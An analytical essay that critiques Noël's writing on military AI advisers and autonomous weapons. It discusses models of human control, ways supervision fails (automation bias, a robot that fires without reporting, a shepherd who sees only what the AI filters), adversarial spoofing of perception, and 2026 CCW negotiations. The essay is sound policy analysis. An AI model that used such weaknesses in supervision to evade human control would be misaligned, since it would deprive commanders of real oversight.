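Noël imagines a coalition commander who imposes a machine's plan on allies and can justify it only by citing the algorithm's conclusions. He is sure they would object strongly if they disliked the orders. They would have good reason to, because a country could design algorithms that favour itself, just as Noël warns that one branch of the forces might favour its own organisation. The commander may also have watched the software succeed for years, while the allies have not. They could also point to the Tornado's crew, who died partly because another country's software used broad criteria.

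In such a case, allies risk either accepting a bad plan unchecked or wrecking a good one by refusing. The commander can partly avoid this problem by defending the plan instead of the machine, explaining what each contingent would do, what it would risk and what would happen if the attack failed. Officers already judge colleagues' plans without knowing exactly how those colleagues arrived at them. But this would not work for a plan like AlphaGo's move, whose merit nobody could see beforehand. The allies would need to have tested the software themselves, and refusing would be reasonable if they had not.

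The other case is an ethical argument from AI's critics, which Noël reports without clearly adopting. An AI uses scattered information, such as the soldiers' physical condition, to suggest that one unit serve as a diversion while another makes the main assault. The critics object that the machine would be deciding the soldiers' fate, and that an algorithm rather than a human decision would justify the losses.

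The argument is too quick to equate a suggestion with a decision, since the officer can still say no. But it is right about an officer who approves the choice without knowing the reason for it. The software might have picked the unit because its soldiers were too tired for the main assault, or because the programmers had given a low value to troops who were easy to replace. An officer could accept the first reason and be appalled by the second. However, if the other choice would kill twice as many soldiers, an officer who rejects the advice only because it came from a machine is responsible for the additional deaths. Alabergère points out that the commander, unlike the machine and its designers, has to account for soldiers' lives to their families and comrades. So the officer should at least know which facts led to the choice, and be willing to defend it to those people on that basis.

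### A strong AI as chief strategist

Noël's long-range argument starts from a scenario in which an AI's advice is so good that refusing it is usually a mistake. He compares strong AI to a satellite navigator, which can offer the fastest route or the one that uses the least fuel. A strong AI could also connect distant events that no human staff would link, and anger and exhaustion would not affect its plans.

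Noël thinks this would shrink the general's part in Clausewitz's trinity of passion, reason and chance. The machine would leave less to judge and would prevent accidents or adapt to them. Automation would leave fewer occasions for courage. Operators would replace warriors, and their job would be to make sure events matched what the politicians wanted, down to the smallest "sub-tactical" detail. In the November editorial, Noël adds that the machine could become more creative and more precise than the strategist.

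One objection to the satnav comparison is that somebody has to enter the destination and choose between speed and fuel. Governments at war are often vague about their aims, sometimes because their members disagree. Noël reports a version of this objection to weak AI, which cannot grasp the ambiguity of human dealings. Strong AI might grasp it, but people would still have to decide how many lives a town is worth. Alabergère raises the same problem with autonomous weapons, for which someone has to set how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given target. Ministers are unlikely to settle such questions in advance for every small action. If programmers or operators settle them instead, they will be exercising judgement in the general's place.

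Chance also remains because a commander, unlike a driver, has an opponent who can change the conditions. In 2008 the American general James Mattis attacked "effects-based operations", a planning method that tries to predict all the direct and indirect results of an action. Mattis thought war too chaotic for such predictions. Noël replies that an advanced AI might do better, though it would not eliminate uncertainty. He also retells a well-known story from the Vietnam War. In 1969, analysts entered all the known data on the two countries, such as population, production and the size of their armies, into a computer to calculate when the United States would win. The result was that it had already won in 1964. Noël takes this as a warning about badly chosen measures, but does not think it rules out machine advice on strategy. A strong AI would presumably choose better measures, but an enemy's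 willingness to go on fighting would still be hard to measure and could change during a war.

His forecast is also hard to reconcile with his view of responsibility. If ignoring the machine is dangerous, officers who lose will look reckless if they rejected its advice but will have an excuse if they followed it. Most would probably follow it, yet remain responsible for decisions they had little real freedom to make. Noël leaves leaders the task of persuading people and giving meaning to what the army does. That task is closer to politics than to generalship, so he may be right about the decline of the general even if chance still plays a part in war.

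The military historian Hew Strachan offers some recent support for treating such a machine as a special case. In *War and Technology*, Strachan (2026) argues that technology has changed how armies fight without overturning the principles of war, but that three things may now amount to a real revolution: the prospect of general AI, the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and software for operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. General AI is still a prospect for him, as strong AI was for Noël in 2018.

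The general-purpose language models of 2026 fall between Noël's weak and strong AI, though they come closer to the looser definition of strong AI in the November editorial. One model can write software, summarise intelligence and argue about strategy, and such models have played national leaders in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises. An army could therefore have a machine adviser on almost any subject well before it had strong AI in the strict sense, and before anyone knew how reliable the advice was on each subject.

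These models can explain their advice in ordinary language, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not match the calculation behind the advice. A commander with a minute to decide could find a fluent wrong answer harder to refuse than a bare symbol on a radar screen. Hawley's advice to build trust separately for each kind of situation is also harder to follow when a single program advises on everything, because an army that has tested the program on supply routes has learned little about whether to let it choose the diversion.

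## How much control humans should keep over autonomous weapons

The Aegis naval defence system has four modes, ranging from one where operators choose each target to one where the system takes whatever action it calculates is best for the ship's survival. Noël cites Aegis to show that automating much of the battlefield would be a less daring step than people think. He expects hypersonic missiles to strengthen the case for automation because they leave so little time to react.

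Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, supports the narrower claim that when a weapon fires too fast for anyone to approve each shot, people control it mostly through what they decide beforehand. The crew chooses the mode and, even with the most automatic setting, decides when to switch the system on and off. The quality of the earlier decision depends on how well the crew knows the surroundings and how long they stay the same. A crew under missile attack on the open sea may know enough, but a crew that sends a robot to patrol a town for six hours probably does not.

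### Three ways to share the decision to fire

Noël's three models of automation differ in how much they rely on decisions that people make in advance. He never sets out who decides what, but his descriptions imply roughly this:

| Model | Who selects the target | Who authorises fire | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal wingman | The leader, though the robot may signal that a target is in range | The leader, each time | The leader, by not giving the order |
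| Flocking | The leader, or the robot within a zone the leader assigns | The leader, either shot by shot or in advance | The leader, if aware of the problem in time |
| "Terminator" | The AI | The AI, within the task it has received | Noël does not say |

The loyal wingman carries extra ammunition, sensors or energy for the leader's vehicle. Its software can learn the leader's habits, watch part of the sky and warn of danger. Noël thinks armies could have it soon and accept it easily, since they are already organized around leaders and subordinates.

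In flocking, the robots can move far from the leader. In Noël's account, they handle the events that people can foresee, and the leader, whom he calls a shepherd, deals with the unforeseen. A "Terminator" might direct a swarm of small drones. It would base its methods on past engagements, thousands of simulated attacks against itself and what it observed at the time.

The important difference between the first two models is that, if the leader does nothing, a wingman does not fire but a flocking robot given permission in advance does.

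### Why the military humanists object

The people Noël calls military humanists have no manifesto but share the belief that war is too serious to leave to algorithms. He describes them with obvious sympathy and at one point seems to adopt their voice, writing that humans start wars, fight and die in them, and end them, so humans must impose their law on the machines. Yet he thinks a compromise is possible between this camp and the supporters of hyperwar. He notes that the humanists' motives differ, but does not mention that their reasons support different amounts of human control.

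One reason is the fear of losing control. People cannot follow a machine's reasoning as it happens, and they tend to trust it too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Noël also cites a Tesla driver who died when his car hit a trailer, apparently because the autopilot could not tell the trailer's white side from the bright sky. The driver had taken his hands off the wheel despite the manufacturer's warnings. He was the human supervisor, so the crash is a reason to doubt supervision as well as automation. It is a stronger argument against flocking than against the wingman, which needs an order before it fires.

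The humanists also expect enemies to find countermeasures. By 2007 Iraqi insurgents had devised more than 90 ways to set off improvised bombs. When the US Army sent robots to destroy the bombs, insurgents placed the bombs high up or built small walls of cement or rubbish around them. In an experiment, a sticker on a stop sign led software to read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy could presumably fool an armed robot in similar ways. This is a good reason to keep people close enough to notice when the enemy changes its methods, though they can do that without approving every shot.

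The moral objection to autonomous weapons rests on two principles: no autonomous machine should kill a human being, and responsibility for each shot must be clear. The second allows a robot to fire by itself if its leader answers for the result, but the first forbids it to kill a person, however carefully the leader drew up its instructions. Noël declines to go through the ethical arguments because experts have repeated them so often. This leaves a gap in his case, because flocking can satisfy the second principle but seems to break the first whenever a robot picks out a crewed vehicle and destroys it.

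Their last reason is that robots in the front line would threaten the soldier's ethos, which Noël says rests on the possibility of giving and receiving death. This is a weak argument about control, because it applies equally to a drone whose distant pilot approves every shot. Soldiers may also mind working with robots less than the humanists expect. Noël reports that some soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their medals to robots that had saved their lives. Michael Kolb, a US Army officer, questioned 746 men and women on operations in 2011, and 80 percent said they liked or appreciated working with robots. But soldiers who like robots that take on dangerous jobs may not accept robots that take over the fighting.

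### Control without domination

Noël's compromise begins with the claim that nothing is absolutely autonomous. Other people train soldiers and give them orders, and software reflects the beliefs and biases of its engineers. An army also judges both soldiers and software by its own values. Noël expects that a Western army would quickly withdraw a robot that ignored harm to civilians. This is plausible, but the army would exercise that control only after the harm had occurred.

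Noël draws on David Mindell, a professor of aeronautics, to consider how much control humans should keep. On a scale from 0, for a system designed entirely around a human, to 10, for full automation, Mindell puts the aerospace projects he studied at about 5, which he calls the "perfect 5". The Apollo spacecraft could have landed on the Moon automatically, but the engineers gave in to pressure and added controls that let the crew take over. NASA's scientists likewise kept the ability to instruct their Mars rovers from Earth, despite communication delays of about twenty minutes. The rovers took four years to do what a geologist on Earth does in a week.

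Neither example shows that 5 is the best setting for a weapon. In Noël's account, Apollo shows what people insisted on, not necessarily what worked best. NASA could accept rovers about 200 times slower than a geologist because it did not think time was decisive. A crew facing a missile cannot accept that kind of delay, so the rover example applies much better to slower parts of war, such as a planned strike on a bridge, where waiting an hour may do little harm.

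Noël concludes that a person must be inside the decision loop and able to take back control when the stakes are high or when the AI has supplied what was needed. In his view, the person need not dominate the loop or be present all the time.

His model for this partnership is the "centaur", a chess player who consults computers but chooses the moves. In 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament with a $20,000 prize, beating grandmasters and supercomputers. Noël credits their reading of their opponents, saying they picked the suggested move most likely to trouble the other player rather than looking for the best one. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, also credited the humans, but in 2010 he attributed the win to their skill in getting their computers to examine positions deeply.

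Today a team of a human and a chess engine would probably not beat an engine playing alone. Engines have become far stronger, and a person who overrules one is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In top correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, almost all games now end in draws. This gives no support to Noël's claim that such teams open "incredible possibilities", though it does not prove that human help is worthless, since two strong engines would mostly draw anyway and any benefit from human help would be hard to see. Noël's own story of AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice also counts against his claim, because a human-engine team might well have rejected the move.

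Noël can fairly reply that the problem can change during a war in ways it can't in chess. The Iraqi insurgents kept changing it, and people had to notice. If human help stays useful for longer in war than it did in chess, that will probably be why, and people will be more useful for noticing that a robot's instructions no longer fit the situation than for choosing its next shot.

### A robot that fires without reporting

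Flocking is supposed to divide the work this way. In the most demanding case Noël describes, a robot has standing permission to destroy hostile craft in its zone. The leader chooses whether the robot sends an alert before each shot or does not report at all.

Checking alerts takes up the leader's time. In an invented example, a leader has ten robots, each robot finds a possible target every five minutes, and the leader needs 15 seconds to judge each target. Two alerts arrive every minute, so checking them takes half of the leader's time. With twenty robots it takes all of it, and the leader can no longer concentrate on the main objective, as flocking was meant to allow. If the robots wait only two seconds after an alert, it informs the leader but leaves no time to stop them.

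Silence from the robot saves the leader's attention but makes errors harder to contain. Suppose the software mistakes a type of friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, as the Patriot's did with the Tornado. If the leader hears about the first shot, they can withdraw permission before the second. Otherwise the leader, though technically able to intervene, has no reason to do so and may learn of the error only after the robot has fired at every such aircraft in the zone. Silence also undermines the division of labour, because a robot that mistakes something unforeseen for a routine target will not pass it on to the shepherd.

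A simple rule that Noël does not mention could prevent much of this danger. The robot could report immediately *after* firing, and stop after one or two shots until the leader renewed its permission. This would not save the first victim, and the pause could be fatal in a mass attack, but it would hardly hinder a patrol that expected few targets.

In the October study, Noël again wavers over whether the leader is inside the loop or on it. He requires a place inside the loop when he discusses Mindell, but a page later he puts the flock's leader on it. Neither term fits a leader who receives no reports.

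Noël considers the objection that a shepherd's control is an illusion, because the shepherd sees only what the AI has selected. He answers that the partnership would still be balanced and satisfactory, since it uses the strengths of both sides. This may be true of its performance, but the objection is about control, and the AI could still make every important decision in a partnership that works well.

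Noël could give a better answer by comparing the software to a commander's staff. Staffs have always chosen what to show commanders, and nobody concludes that generals control nothing. But a general can question the staff and hear from units that disagree with it. A leader acting as a shepherd would need something similar, such as a second sensor that the same software does not filter, or regular samples of what the software left out. More sources of information would make the leader's control less illusory. Without them, the system that mislabels an aircraft also supplies the information the leader uses to check the label.

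### If effectiveness decides

Noël prefers to keep people involved, but two of his admissions weaken that preference. In the November editorial, he grants that a human presence could become useless or even counterproductive where weapons are too fast and events too complex for people to grasp. He also writes that combat effectiveness will "surely" be the essential criterion for which model wins, though by December he had changed "surely" to "perhaps".

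If effectiveness decides how much control humans keep, flocking will last only where human direction makes the robots fight better. Mindell's scale and the centaurs were meant to show that people improve results, but neither shows this for fast combat. The remaining argument for human control is moral, and Noël mostly leaves it to others. He expects people to keep the central place but to give robots more autonomy as the machines become more reliable and soldiers get used to them. He doesn't say at what point this should stop.

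Still, effectiveness need not be the only test of a weapon. Noël himself expects that an army would withdraw a robot for ignoring civilians, which assumes that armies sometimes give up weapons for reasons other than effectiveness. Governments can also make rules before the most automated army sets the standard for everyone else.

### National and international rules

French policy sets roughly the same limit as Noël. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning ones that could change their own rules for engaging targets without a human command assessing the situation. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under human control, and France has defended a similar distinction internationally. Flocking could fit the permitted category if the leader sets the zone and the rules and the robots cannot alter them. "Terminator" is harder to classify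 because it plans its own attack but does not give itself the task. A government that wanted one could argue that it was only partially autonomous.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement than keeping a human in the loop, which is how people often describe American policy. Most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need a senior review before development and another before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, as Aegis does, are exempt. The directive could therefore allow a flock that has been given permission in advance to fire. On this point Noël is closer to the Pentagon than one would expect from his sympathy for the humanists.

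States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that a weapon counts as autonomous if it selects on its own which objects within a class of targets to attack, but not if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation. Noël's robot, told to destroy anything hostile in its zone, clearly counts as autonomous. The chair added that the classification depends on what a system is capable of doing. A flocking robot would therefore seem to count even when its leader approves every shot, whereas for Noël the answer depends on how the leader uses it.

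A weapon is not illegal just because it is autonomous. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the expert group GGE on LAWS, called for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Noël restricts his robot to a zone and a kind of target, but sets no time limit or maximum number of shots. The draft would probably have allowed the robot if he had added both.

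The final version is a compromise. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says that it still requires control and human judgement. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted the text to apply the word "human" to control as well as judgement. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it does not demand constant direct human control, and that weapons may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised in advance. That reading would allow considerable use of flocking.

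The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a stricter rule that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The rule would treat two versions of Noël's robot differently. The October version could destroy any "element" it recognised as hostile, which might include a soldier on foot. The December version could destroy only hostile craft, so the ban might permit it, even though a craft may have people inside.

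In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to ThePrint, the United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Supporters of new rules reply that existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, and may leave gaps in accountability.

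Because the treaty works by consensus, its members settled for two more years of talks to develop rules, which may or may not be binding. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed going straight to negotiations. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. Until the states agree on firmer rules, each army will decide, within the existing laws of war, how long a robot's permission to fire lasts and whether it must report its shots.
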